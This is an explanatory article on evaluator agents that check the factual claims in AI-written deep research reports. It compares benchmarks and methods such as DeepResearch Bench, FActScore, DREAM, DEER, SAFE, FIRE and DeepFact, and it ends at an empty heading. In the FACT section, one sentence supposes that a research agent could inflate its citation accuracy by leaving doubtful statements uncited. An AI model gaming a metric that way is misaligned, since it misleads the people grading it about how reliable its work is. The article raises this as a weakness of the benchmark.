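# Evaluator agents that investigate the factual claims in AI-written reports

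## Why long reports are hard to grade, and what static graders can see

An evaluator agent is an AI system that checks another AI system's work by gathering evidence about it. Researchers have begun to use these agents on deep research reports, which are long, sourced texts that an AI agent writes after searching the web in several steps. One report can contain a hundred or more claims. A claim is a single checkable factual statement, usually a sentence or part of one. Most reports have no answer key, and human checking is slow. According to *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a thorough expert review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes.

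Most automatic graders for these reports are static, meaning they gather no evidence beyond a fixed set of materials. They compare the report with a stored answer, judge it from the materials they are given, or open only the pages it cites. How well this works depends on what kind of text a report is.

### How a report comes about, and why two good ones differ

OpenAI released its deep research agent in February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a report "at the level of a research analyst", built from hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes. By spring, Google, Perplexity and xAI had comparable products.

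*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's basic loop to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, which are short extracts from the pages, and a fetch returns a page itself. The agent repeats these steps until it has a pool of documents D, then writes a report r from the user's question q and that pool, so that r = f(q, D). Yu and colleagues contrast this with "deep search", where an agent looks for one specific fact. Somebody can write down the answer to a deep search question beforehand, but a research question asks for a synthesis, and agents typically fail at this by overlooking a conflict between two sources, filling a gap in the evidence with something the model reproduces imperfectly from its training, or drifting away from what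 the user asked. The first two failures tend to leave false claims in fluent prose.

Two experts given the same query will write different reports that may be equally good. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the basic difficulty in grading long reports. For example, if a city asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, one competent analyst might organise the answer around purchase and running costs, and another around depots, grid connections and winter range. They might cite different documents and name different manufacturers without either making a mistake.

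AI agents vary at least as much, even when the request stays the same. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one open-ended cybersecurity prompt to Google's Deep Research ten times in April 2026 and compared the ten reports pair by pair. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both sets together. The median was 0.12 for named entities (organisations, products, hacking groups and so on) and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 addresses, so a typical pair shared roughly 35 entities and one or two addresses. Agreement was highest for geopolitical actors and hacking groups, which are limited in number, and close to zero for security products and techniques.

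The study covered only one system, one prompt and one field, and it did not test whether any of the ten reports was right. Some of the spread may also come from the search engine rather than the agent. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, found that the same query sent twice in quick succession returned noticeably different results, and that the differences were larger after a week. Still, the figures make it hard to imagine what a single correct report would look like.

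### Three static ways of grading

Reference comparison scores an output by how well it matches a stored correct answer. For short answers this can be an exact match. For translations and summaries, researchers long used BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the word sequences an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) grants that such metrics are efficient and reproducible, but notes that they require a target that can be formally specified. The Google experiment illustrates what happens without one. When the first of the ten reports is used as the key and the second is graded by the overlap in entities, the second scores about 12 out of 100, although the same system wrote both from the same prompt.

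A looser kind of answer key lists what a good report should contain. It allows different wordings and structures, but people have to write it. Ben Avraham and colleagues say that ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with hand-made criteria, took more than 2,800 hours of expert work. These lists also go out of date, since a point that was essential and correct when the expert wrote it may be neither a year later.

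The fixed-context judge needs no key at all. It is a language model that scores an output using only the material it was given and what it learned in training. You and colleagues write this as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and J is the model. C may include the user's question, a scoring guide, examples of graded work, or a reference text. The verdict may be a score, a preference between two outputs or, for a single claim, a label such as supported, contradicted or undecided. With x and C, a judge of this kind can assess whether a report answers the question, whether its argument is coherent, whether one page contradicts another, and whether a statement conflicts with something widely known before the end of the model's training.

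For anything outside the pair (x, C), the judge has only the model's memory to rely on. You et al. distinguish two kinds of missing evidence: the present state of something, such as a live web page or the contents of a file, and facts that neither the context nor the model's training contains. Their example of the second is whether a stated drug dosage matches current prescribing information. In both cases the judge still returns a verdict, based on what seems plausible. It can therefore accept an invented statistic of a reasonable size, or mistake a correct statement about last month's events for a fabrication. A better model has smaller gaps in general knowledge, but its training also ends on some date, and deep research reports are often about later developments.

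A citation check tests whether the source cited for a claim supports it, not whether the claim is true. The grader fetches the cited page, so it does use text from outside the report, but the agent under evaluation chose that page. The check is worth doing and is good at catching claims that don't match their sources, but it can't find evidence that appears only in other sources.

### DeepResearch Bench

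The standard benchmark of 2025 combines these methods. Du and colleagues started from 96,147 real queries to a chatbot with web search, used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and sorted those by topic. Experts then wrote 100 tasks across 22 fields in the same proportions, half in Chinese and half in English. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) refines the benchmark's prompts and adds checklists, arguing that scoring only the finished report does not adequately reflect how well the agent searched. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) treats it as the primary benchmark for general-purpose research agents.

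One half of the benchmark, RACE, scores quality. For each task a judge model sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then writes specific criteria under each dimension, with weights of their own. Du and colleagues found that a model scoring reports one at a time tends to give all of them high marks, so RACE supplies a second report as a yardstick and has the judge score both on every criterion. The weighted totals go into a ratio:

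final score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(yardstick))

If the judge gives the report a total of 7.2 and the reference report 8.0, the final score is 7.2 / 15.2, or 47.4 out of 100. A report that equals the reference scores 50. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, as of April 2025, wrote the reference reports, and a Gemini model is the judge. The same Google product scored highest, at 48.9, which is about what one would expect when a system is compared with its own earlier output. OpenAI's agent came second with 47.0.

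RACE is therefore a fixed-context judge with another report inside C, despite the word "reference" in its full name. Nobody has certified that other report as correct, and an error that both reports share hardly changes the ratio. None of the four dimensions concerns truth. RACE also removes citation formatting before scoring, because long or complicated citations interfere with the judge's scoring, so the judge assesses the prose without its sources.

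FACT, the other half, checks citations. A model extracts pairs of statement and web address from the report and merges duplicates. The program downloads the text of each page, and the model labels each pair either "support" or "not support", depending on whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy for a task is the share of pairs that are supported, or zero if the report has no pairs, and the benchmark averages this over the 100 tasks. It also counts supported pairs per report. Perplexity's agent reached 90.2% accuracy with 31 supported pairs per report, and Google's reached 81.4% with 111. On average, nearly a fifth of the Google agent's cited statements failed the check, but its reports had more than three times as many supported statements as Perplexity's.

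The support judgement seems fairly sound. On 100 pairs that people had also labelled, the model matched 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels, though the sample is small. The bigger limitation is that a statement without an address never becomes a pair, so an agent could raise its citation accuracy by leaving its shakiest statements uncited.

### Cited, supported and true

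A claim can cite a page that doesn't support it, and it can be false even if the page does support it. People often fail to distinguish between whether a claim has a citation, whether the cited page supports it, and whether it is true.

Suppose a 2026 report states that the city council of Norvale, an invented city, has 31 seats, and links to the council's own website. The linked page dates from 2021 and gives the number as 31, but a reform cut the council to 27 seats in 2025, so the claim is false. A citation check would still correctly return "support", because it tests only whether the page supports the claim. A fixed-context judge would not help, since its model's training data is unlikely to include anything about Norvale's council. A reference comparison would work only if somebody had stored the number and kept it current. If the report had instead given the correct number, 27, and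 linked to the same page, the citation check would have failed a true claim.

Ben Avraham and colleagues call the first mistake the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy". A report can have entirely accurate citations and still be wrong or obsolete, so their evaluation framework, DREAM, scores citations and factuality separately. The citation metric is the harmonic mean of the share of checkable claims that carry a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support, so a low value for either pulls the score down even if the other is high. For factuality, they ignore the report's citations and search for outside evidence on each claim. They also classified five earlier deep research benchmarks by method and found that all five used language models and fixed workflows for grading, rather than agents. Later experiments with deliberately planted errors showed how much RACE and FACT can miss.

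The mere presence of a citation may give almost no information about whether a claim is true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies from PerplexityAI, an early answer engine with web search. Of the sentences that Wikipedia supported, 36.0% had a citation, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Current systems cite far more densely, so these numbers have surely changed, but it still seems wrong to treat a citation alone as evidence of truth.

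### From small facts to agents that inspect

*FActScore* (Min et al.) grades long texts that mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. It splits each text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI at 71.5%. Because this cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a model whether the fact is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. The method assumes that whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked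 against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but a report on a disputed policy question, with sources that disagree, meets none of them. FActScore also doesn't penalise omissions, since it counts only the facts a text contains. It is a static grader by the definition above because its encyclopedia is fixed in advance. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source implementation, but FActScore's larger influence is the practice of checking a long text one small statement at a time, which FACT and DREAM share.

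The other line of work began with software. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave three coding agents 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements in all, and three human experts debated until they agreed on which requirements each agent had met. The paper then compared a single language model with an agent judge that could map a project's files, locate the relevant one and open it. On the coding agent OpenHands, the agent judge agreed with the human consensus on 90.4% of requirements and the single model on 60.4%. Agreement rose as the judge got more access to the evidence. A stripped-down judge that could only answer the final question reached 65.0%. Adding a map of the files raised this to 76.0%, then reading them to 82.2%, and locating the right one to 90.4%. Adding a memory of past verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to another. The agent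 judge and the single model each cost about $30 for the whole benchmark, but the agent judge took two hours rather than eleven minutes.

Two other figures from that study, 0.3% for the agent judge and 31% for the single model, are differences between totals. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, incorrectly reports them as the rates at which each judge's decisions differed from the human majority. The humans concluded that OpenHands had met 42.9% of the requirements, while the agent judge's total was 42.6% and the single model's was 11.5%. Counted requirement by requirement, the agent judge disagreed with the humans 9.6% of the time and the single model 39.6%. Totals can hide disagreement because errors in opposite directions cancel. When Zhuge and colleagues also gave the single model a trace, the record of the coding agent's steps, its total also came within 0.3 points of the human one, yet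 it still disagreed with the humans on 29% of individual requirements. The two-point margin of the automatic FActScore is also a difference between totals, so it may hide disagreements too.

The coding results also don't automatically carry over to research reports. A judge can check whether a program saved its output in the right folder by opening the folder, but the evidence for a claim about the world may be missing, contradictory or behind a paywall. Later systems have nonetheless extended agent judging towards research reports. In an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues list evaluators such as VerifiAgent that check factual claims with a search engine and calculations with a Python interpreter. *AgentSearchBench* applies agent judges to 130 long web-research tasks with cited answers. *AJ-Bench*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, tests the agent judges themselves, with search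 as one of three domains.

The term "agent judge" is now used rather loosely. You et al. include any evaluator that carries out explicit checks and uses their results, so even a panel of models that only criticise one another's reasoning qualifies. Such a panel could debate the Norvale claim without learning of the reform. A narrower category is more useful for factual claims. An investigating evaluator is an AI evaluator that gathers its own evidence, by searching, reading or running checks, before it gives a verdict.

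## How an evaluator decides what to check

An evaluator that can search the web still has to decide what to search for. A long report contains more claims than most budgets allow it to check, and some faults, such as a missing fact, don't correspond to any claim in the text. You et al. call this work planning and divide it into two parts. What-to-check planning sets the targets, which may be claims taken from the report, general criteria, or questions written for one task. How-to-check planning sets the order of the checks, where to look for evidence for each one, and when to stop. In a report on electric buses, for example, deciding to check each model's stated range is what-to-check planning. Deciding to look for that range in independent road tests, and to open the manufacturer's brochure only if there are none, is how-to-check planning.

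Some evaluators, such as EvalPlanner from the survey, write a complete plan and then follow it to a verdict. Others plan as they go. Evaluation Agent, which assesses visual output, chooses the next aspect to inspect after seeing the results so far and stops when it has enough evidence. The evaluators of research reports described below mostly decide early what to check, and they usually check claims.

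### Cutting a report into claims

Splitting text into small facts, as FActScore does, makes errors easy to locate, but the model that does the splitting also makes mistakes. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels whole sentences, copied word for word from the report, to keep splitting errors out of the labels and to let future evaluators that split text differently use the same data. A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is. To compare its evaluator with older ones that judge small facts, *DeepFact* combines their verdicts on the facts in each sentence. The sentence is contradictory if any fact is contradicted, inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one is undecided, and supported otherwise.

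The choice of unit strongly affects the error rate. Suppose that 95% of the small facts in a report are correct, each sentence contains four of them, and the errors fall independently. Then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the sentences are fully correct. The same report has an error rate of 5% counted by facts and about 19% counted by sentences, so it makes little sense to compare two evaluators' figures without knowing what each counts.

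A claim can also become ambiguous out of context. One of the datasets that Huang and colleagues re-examined contains the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. This is correct for the Japanese company Lawson, Inc., but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939, and the claim doesn't specify which is meant. Research reports contain many sentences that depend on earlier ones, through phrases such as "this increase" or "the second option".

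Two common remedies are to rewrite the claim so that it stands alone, which risks filling in the wrong name or year, or to keep the original wording and pass the surrounding text along with it. DeepFact's evaluator reads the full report to work out what a claim means. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a smaller context. A model first cuts the report into segments, keeping each heading with the text below it and avoiding single-sentence segments. An agent then extracts statements involving details such as numbers, dates, events, places or people, and judges each one using the whole segment and the original research task as context. Shorter inputs are easier for the model to handle, and the program can check several segments at once. The agent can check a sentence about sales "that year" if the year appears in the same segment, but it can't see a definition from five pages earlier.

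The agent looks up claims whether or not the report cites a source for them. Its instructions are to concentrate on the core claims that public sources can confirm or refute rather than verify every sentence, and the model decides which claims are core.

Wang and colleagues' published averages suggest that the agent checks far fewer statements per thousand characters in long reports. DeepSeek's reports averaged about 5,500 characters, and the agent checked an average of 25 statements in each, or 4.6 per thousand characters. Google's averaged 51,800 characters and 87 checked statements (1.7 per thousand), and OpenAI's averaged 41,300 characters and 46 checked statements (1.1 per thousand). Long reports may contain more explanation and fewer facts per page, but the agent may also be passing over more of their facts. The averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

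### Claims without a citation

A sentence without a citation may still rest on a source, because writers often cite once and then discuss the same finding for a paragraph or more. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks from LG AI Research, therefore gives its claim-extraction model the full report every time it runs. Each run extracts claims from only 20 sentences, because language models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text. The model also assigns each claim to one of six types, which determines whether the claim is verified.

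| Type | Kind of claim | Goes on to verification? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Has no citation, but an earlier sentence in the same section cites the evidence | Yes |
| C | Has no citation, but an earlier section cites the evidence | Yes |
| D | Repeats earlier content, as in a conclusion | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs outside evidence, but the report offers no source | No |

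For types B and C, the model names the earlier sentences on which the claim depends, and the program adds their citations to the claim's own. Han and colleagues call this back-tracking. If C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which s depends, the sources to check are:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ all C(k) for k in R(s)

Suppose a report cites a trade journal for the price of a bus battery, and two sentences later states, without a citation, that the battery makes up a third of the bus's purchase price. DeepResearch Bench's citation check would skip the later claim because it has no citation, but DEER would check it against the trade journal.

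Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 claims of types B and C that the model had already classified correctly. On average, 71% of the citations it collected belonged to the claim, and it found 74% of the citations it should have found. A cruder method, which takes every citation in a window of size 15 around the claim, found 93%, but only 56% of the citations it collected belonged to the claim. Back-tracking gives the verifier fewer irrelevant pages to read, but it misses about a quarter of the relevant ones, so a claim may fail because its supporting page is missing.

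The extraction step also misses some claims. People listed 728 claims by hand from two reports, and GPT-5-mini, working in batches of 20 sentences, recovered 90.7% of them, as judged by a larger model. It was worse at sorting claims into the six types, with an F1 score, which counts both missed and wrong assignments, of 67.5 out of 100. These sorting errors are a weak point in the design because a cited claim mistakenly sorted into type E never reaches the verifier. Two reports are also a small basis for these estimates.

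DEER's example of type F is a statement that certain solar panels last 50 years without degrading, with no source anywhere in the report. A reader would particularly want this checked, but DEER does not search for outside evidence. The only effect of such claims is to lower a separate score for evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that belong to types A to C. DEER's "Claim Factuality" is the share of type A to C claims that the report's own sources support. It is therefore a citation check, despite its name, though it covers much more of the text than earlier citation checks did. The agent in DeepResearchEval could look up the solar panel claim if it considered the claim important enough.

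### Choosing claims under a budget

In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that one difficult claim can take a person hours to settle. They wanted experts to label the claims, so they chose 40 from each report based on two properties of each claim.

The first is importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The report's main argument would collapse without a level 5 claim. A level 3 claim is helpful background, and a level 1 claim is irrelevant text or a leftover from faulty splitting. Each level has a quota. *DeepFact* gives example quotas of 40% from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1, so a batch of 40 contains 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0 claims. If a level has too few claims, its unused places go to the other levels.

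The second property is risk. An automatic fact-checker gives a first opinion on every claim. A claim that it considers supported gets a weight of 1, and a claim that it considers unsupported or doubtful gets a weight ρ greater than 1. Within an importance level, the chance of drawing claim j is its weight divided by the total weight of the level:

P(j) = w(j) / Σ w(k)

This suits the purpose of DeepFact, which is to test evaluators on difficult and important claims. But the share of false claims in the sample is not the report's error rate. Suppose an importance level contains 100 claims and the automatic checker flags 20 of them. If half of the flagged claims and 5% of the other 80 are false, the true error rate is 14%. If ρ is 3, the total weight is 20 × 3 + 80 = 140, and the chance of drawing a flagged claim is 60/140, or 43%. The expected share of false claims in a small sample is then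 about 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.05, or 24%, which is ten percentage points above the true rate.

The evaluator can correct for this by counting each flagged claim in the sample as a third of an unflagged one, which brings the estimate back to 14%. It can make a similar correction for the importance quotas if it records how many claims the report has at each level. But it can't estimate the error rate at a level with a quota of zero, because the sample contains no claims from that level. The effect of the importance quotas is also harder to predict than that of the risk weights. Central claims might contain fewer errors because the research agent worked harder on them, or more because they combine several sources.

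DREAM's selection can't be corrected in this way. Its factuality check asks a model for the 30 claims most salient to the research question and verifies only those. If a report has 100 claims, the other 70 could all be false without changing the score. The limit might also cover every claim in a short report but only a third of those in a long one, so two reports with equal scores may have had very different amounts of checking. One could defend the limit by arguing that readers rely mostly on the main claims.

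### Researching the question before grading

To find what a report left out, an evaluator needs its own idea of what a good answer contains. DREAM gets one by researching the user's question before it grades anything. Ben Avraham and colleagues base this on what they call "capability parity", the principle that an evaluator should have abilities similar to the research agent's, including retrieving, verifying and reasoning over information.

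An agent with web search, and with optional tools for finding scientific preprints and code, studies the question and then writes two sets of tests. The first contains yes/no questions about key facts that a complete answer should mention. The second contains open questions about the report's reasoning, each with a validation plan that specifies what to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere, and how to compare them. For the bus report, a reasoning question might be whether the claimed savings would remain if electricity prices rose. The plan would be to find the price assumed in the report, look up current tariffs, and check whether the conclusion still holds. The agent writes both sets from the question alone, so every report on that question gets the same tests, although You et al. describe DREAM's checks as "report-specific".

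The main example in the DREAM paper is a request for a compliance update on TikTok in the United States, especially the deadline for its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business. RACE, the quality half of DeepResearch Bench, writes its criteria without searching. For this request, it checks whether the report identifies the relevant law, gives the initial deadline and the conditions for extending it, and covers the lawsuits. A report written a year earlier could meet all of these criteria. DREAM's agent did its research in December 2025, and its 14 questions include whether the report gives the current deadline as January 23, 2026, whether it mentions the deal ByteDance signed in mid-December to create an American joint venture, and whether it explains that ByteDance would own 19.9% and American investors a majority. An outdated report fails these questions however well it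 is written. In later experiments, DREAM's scores dropped for such reports.

DREAM then gives each test to the simplest evaluator that can run it. The reasoning questions go to an agent with search tools, because the plan for checking them requires outside evidence. The agent starts from 10 points and deducts some for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores. Factuality and citations go to fixed sequences of steps. The yes/no questions go to a plain language model without tools, because they already contain the facts and the model only has to check whether the report includes them.

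Ben Avraham and colleagues had people rate the tests for relevance, clarity and verifiability, and also rated the validation plans of the reasoning questions for soundness. The raters used a scale from 1 to 3, which the paper converts to 0 to 1. The researchers compared tests from three sources: a plain model writing in one step, an agent working in several steps without searching, and the full agent with retrieval.

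| Tests | Plain model | Agent without retrieval | Agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-fact questions, average | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Key-fact questions, verifiability | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning questions, average | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning questions, verifiability | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Retrieval produced most of the improvement on the key-fact questions, which makes sense because a model can't write a precise question about a deal it has no information on. On the reasoning questions, working in several steps helped more than retrieval. The raters agreed moderately on relevance and clarity (0.58 on Kendall's W, where 1 is complete agreement) and more strongly on verifiability (0.78) and the soundness of the plans (0.86).

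These ratings are good, but they concern individual questions. A rater could mark all 14 TikTok questions as relevant and clear even if the list lacked the fact that a compliance officer most needed. The questions also have equal weight, because the key-fact score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions. One of the 14 is whether the report mentions that TikTok has about 170 million American users, and leaving this out of a legal update lowers the score as much as leaving out the deadline. The list also mainly reflects what one agent found during one search, so one of two equally good reports can score higher than the other.

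### Plans that people write, and what happens when a plan is wrong

People can write the plan instead. Han and colleagues did this for the quality half of DEER. They score every report on the same 101 items because they doubt that scores are comparable when the criteria change with each task. For each task, a domain expert also wrote a list of required content, and a second expert from the same field reviewed it for omissions and ambiguities. Wang and colleagues let a model add one to three quality dimensions for each task and assign weights to all of them. This takes much less work but involves no research and no expert.

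*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web-search agents, uses a hand-built plan for each task, in the form of a rubric tree that breaks large requirements into smaller ones. The designers mark each node as sequential or parallel and as critical or non-critical. Sequential checks depend on the ones before them, while parallel checks are independent. If a critical check fails, the requirement above it fails too. If a non-critical check fails, the requirement loses only part of its credit.

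Suppose the task is to find an electric bus with a range above 300 kilometres and to state its price. The evaluator first checks whether the answer names a real model, and looks up the range only if it does, so the checks are sequential. The range is critical, because a bus that falls short doesn't answer the request. The price could be non-critical. DREAM's flat list of questions can't represent the order of the checks or which ones are critical, and it gives a point for the price even when the bus is the wrong one.

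The trees also need checking. *Mind2Web 2* instructs reviewers to read the task and its tree, look at how the nodes divide and order the work and how the scores combine, and consult the evaluation script if the tree alone is unclear. Reviewers must then choose "Strongly Agree", "Agree with Reservations" or "Disagree" and justify the choice in writing. This review is slow, but it means a person checks the tree before it is used to reach verdicts.

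A flawed rubric or extraction constrains every judgment that follows, and later steps rarely repair it. You et al. call this risk "upstream lock-in." If the extractor misses a claim, that claim gets no verdict. If it attaches "that year" to the wrong year, the evaluator may carefully research a claim the report never made and return a correct verdict on it. In a rubric tree, a mistaken requirement in a critical node can fail a whole branch.

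DREAM's key-fact questions are especially vulnerable to errors in the test itself. If the planning agent had taken the TikTok deadline from an outdated page, every report with the right date would have failed that question, and a report that relied on the same page would have passed. The plain model that applies the questions has no search tool, so it could not have checked the date. Sending each test to the simplest evaluator that can handle it saves money but removes a chance to catch such errors. Grading more reports would not help, because every report on the question is graded with the same faulty test and the error doesn't average out. Capability parity offers limited protection, since an evaluator with the same search tools as the research agent may well find the same misleading page.

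One advantage of a written plan is that people can inspect it. You et al. note that when each step leaves a record, people can trace a verdict back through the steps that produced it. A person could read the 14 TikTok questions in a minute or two and look up the doubtful ones, which is far less work than reviewing the reports. They would also see that the list soon goes out of date. One question is whether the report conveys that about 31 days remain until the deadline, counted from late December 2025. A report written two weeks later with the correct number of days would have failed that question.

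## How one claim is investigated

Once an evaluator has picked a claim, it needs to find evidence, keep track of what it has found, and decide when it has enough. You and colleagues describe this process with four formulas:

a(t) ~ π(· | s(t))

o(t) = Ω(a(t))

s(t+1) = u(s(t), a(t), o(t))

ŷ = g(s(T))

The state s(t) is everything the evaluator has at step t. At the start, s(0) contains the text under evaluation and any context that came with it. The policy π, usually a language model with instructions, picks an action a(t), such as a search query or a page to open. The tilde means that the choice may be partly random, so two runs can take different actions from the same state. Ω is whatever carries out the action, such as a search engine, and o(t) is the observation it returns. The function u uses the observation to update the state. The process ends at step T, and g turns the final state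 into the verdict ŷ.

Suppose a report falsely claims that Norvale's council has 31 seats. The state s(0) contains the claim and the report around it. The evaluator searches for the size of the council, and one of the snippets added to its state mentions a reform in 2025. It then opens the page about the reform and reads that the council now has 27 seats. After these two actions (T = 2), it stops and returns "contradicted". A fixed-context judge has T = 0 because it goes straight from s(0) to a verdict.

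The notation is very general, but it helps locate mistakes. A bad verdict can come from a poor query (π), a search engine that ranks the right page too low (Ω), a summary that drops the decisive detail (u), or a misreading of good evidence (g). The function g uses only the final state, so a detail that u drops can't affect the verdict unless the evaluator retrieves it again.

### Fixed sequences and plans that change

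Some evaluators plan their checks before they start, and others plan them as they go. You and colleagues also count as agents systems whose designers prescribed every check. One system can combine all three approaches. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "agent" in a system's name whether a surprising search result can change what the system does next.

DREAM is a good example. Its name is short for "Deep Research Evaluation with Agentic Metrics", but Ben Avraham and colleagues themselves classify its factuality module as a workflow, and every claim goes through the same steps:

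1. A language model writes several search queries about the claim.
2. A search tool runs them, and the program removes duplicate results.
3. The model goes through the retrieved text looking for passages that confirm the claim, and in a separate pass for passages that refute it.
4. A judge model reads the claim with both sets of passages and picks a label.

The queries leave out the claimed value. To check whether inflation dropped to 2%, for example, the module searches for "current inflation rate", because a query containing "2%" would favour pages that repeat the number. The separate pass for opposing passages serves the same purpose. These are sensible precautions, and some of the more flexible systems below lack them. But if the search turns up little, the judge can't start another one and can only label the claim unverifiable.

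DREAM's factuality module is still an investigating evaluator, even though it follows a fixed sequence. The fixed sequence makes the amount of work easy to predict. Every claim also gets the same treatment, which makes scores easier to compare but means that an easy claim gets as much work as a hard one.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which research agents write academic surveys, also describes its evaluation framework as agent-based. However, the framework checks cited statements with a fixed procedure much like the citation check in DeepResearch Bench.

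### From snippets to whole documents

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is the usual point of comparison for later systems. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. It starts from a question and a long answer, and a language model does the following:

1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it stands alone, for instance by replacing "it" with the name of the bus.
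3. It checks whether the fact is relevant to the question, and sets it aside if not.
4. It writes a series of Google queries about each remaining fact, taking earlier results into account.
5. It decides whether the results, taken together, support the fact.

SAFE is partly adaptive, because one search can influence the wording of the next. But the number of searches is fixed in advance, and the verdict comes only after the last one. SAFE judges from search snippets without opening the pages. Snippets work well for facts stated in one sentence on the web, such as a person's birthplace. They work less well if the evidence is in a table or depends on a condition stated elsewhere in the document.

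Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, object to the fixed number of searches. A model doesn't need several searches to confirm something widely known, they argue, while a difficult claim may need more than the designer allowed. Their system takes a single claim as input and combines searching and judging in one repeated decision:

f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if the model is confident; otherwise a new search query

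Here c is the claim, E is the evidence so far, and k is what the model learned in training. E is empty at first, so the model may give a verdict without searching. If it writes a query instead, the program adds the returned snippets to E and the model decides again. After a maximum number of searches, a separate prompt makes the model give a verdict based on the information it has.

FIRE often skips the search. On a dataset called BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini settled most claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning first. For those claims, FIRE was a fixed-context judge. When Xie and colleagues required at least one search for every claim, search costs on their development data nearly doubled and the verdicts did not improve. They concluded that most of these claims were simple enough for the model to judge with few searches or none. That seems reasonable for general knowledge,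 but less so for the recent figures and specialised findings in a deep research report.

Wang and colleagues instruct the fact-checking agent in DeepResearchEval to search for information on every statement before judging it. The agent, which runs on GPT-5-mini, writes a numbered plan, carries out a step, and revises the plan if the result requires it. It has a Google search tool that returns ten results, a tool that downloads the text of a web page, and another for Wikipedia articles. Its main advance over SAFE and FIRE is that it can open pages. This lets it follow a promising snippet to its source, although it isn't required to.

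Each run of the agent covers a whole segment of the report and may take at most 30 turns, so all the statements in that segment share those turns. If a segment contains ten statements to check, that leaves an average of three turns for each. The settings allow several tool calls in one turn, but the agent is instructed to make them one at a time.

When the run ends, the agent receives a final prompt with instructions to stop searching and produce a structured record. For each statement, the record contains a label, the reasoning, and a list of sources with their addresses and relevant excerpts. Anyone who doubts a verdict can start from the passage the agent relied on.

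DeepFact-Eval, by Huang and colleagues, goes furthest into the documents. It checks one sentence at a time, in these stages:

1. It reads the full report to establish what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries, worded differently so as to cover the relevant literature broadly.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a smaller, cheaper model summarises each one.
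4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, asking for details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. It judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it goes back to the second stage, and otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

The agent can go through the cycle at most twice and keep at most 40 sources. The follow-up questions are the most useful idea here because they let the agent recover details from a document that its summary left out. Some summarising is necessary because a model can't fit dozens of full papers into its context, but a general summary may omit the sample size or test condition on which the claim depends.

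In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the agent checked a sentence stating that exact-match and F1 scores, which are common for short answers, become less applicable as answers grow longer. The agent treated this as two claims and found papers showing that these scores are standard for short-answer questions, and others showing that overlap-based scores correlate poorly with human judgments of long answers. It returned "supported" with sources for both claims. A checker that found evidence only for the first claim might have missed that the second is the main point of the sentence.

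Huang and colleagues also built a cheaper but somewhat less accurate version that investigates five or ten related claims together, so that the claims share searches and documents.

| Evaluator | How it chooses the next step | What it reads | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM's factuality module | Fixed sequence | Retrieved web text, sorted into supporting and opposing passages | After the last step |
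| SAFE | Writes each query in light of earlier results | Snippets | After a set number of searches |
| FIRE | Chooses between a verdict and another query | Snippets | When confident, when queries repeat, or at a limit |
| DeepResearchEval's agent | Follows a plan that it can revise | Snippets and web pages | When it has finished the segment, or after 30 turns |
| DeepFact-Eval | Repeats a set cycle if evidence is insufficient | Document summaries, then answers to detailed questions | When evidence is sufficient, or after two cycles |

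The limits in the last column are hard to compare because they count different units and apply to different amounts of text. Two cycles of DeepFact-Eval may involve ten searches, 40 documents and a set of questions for each document, all for one sentence. DeepResearchEval's agent may have to cover a page of text in 30 turns.

### The same claim at three depths

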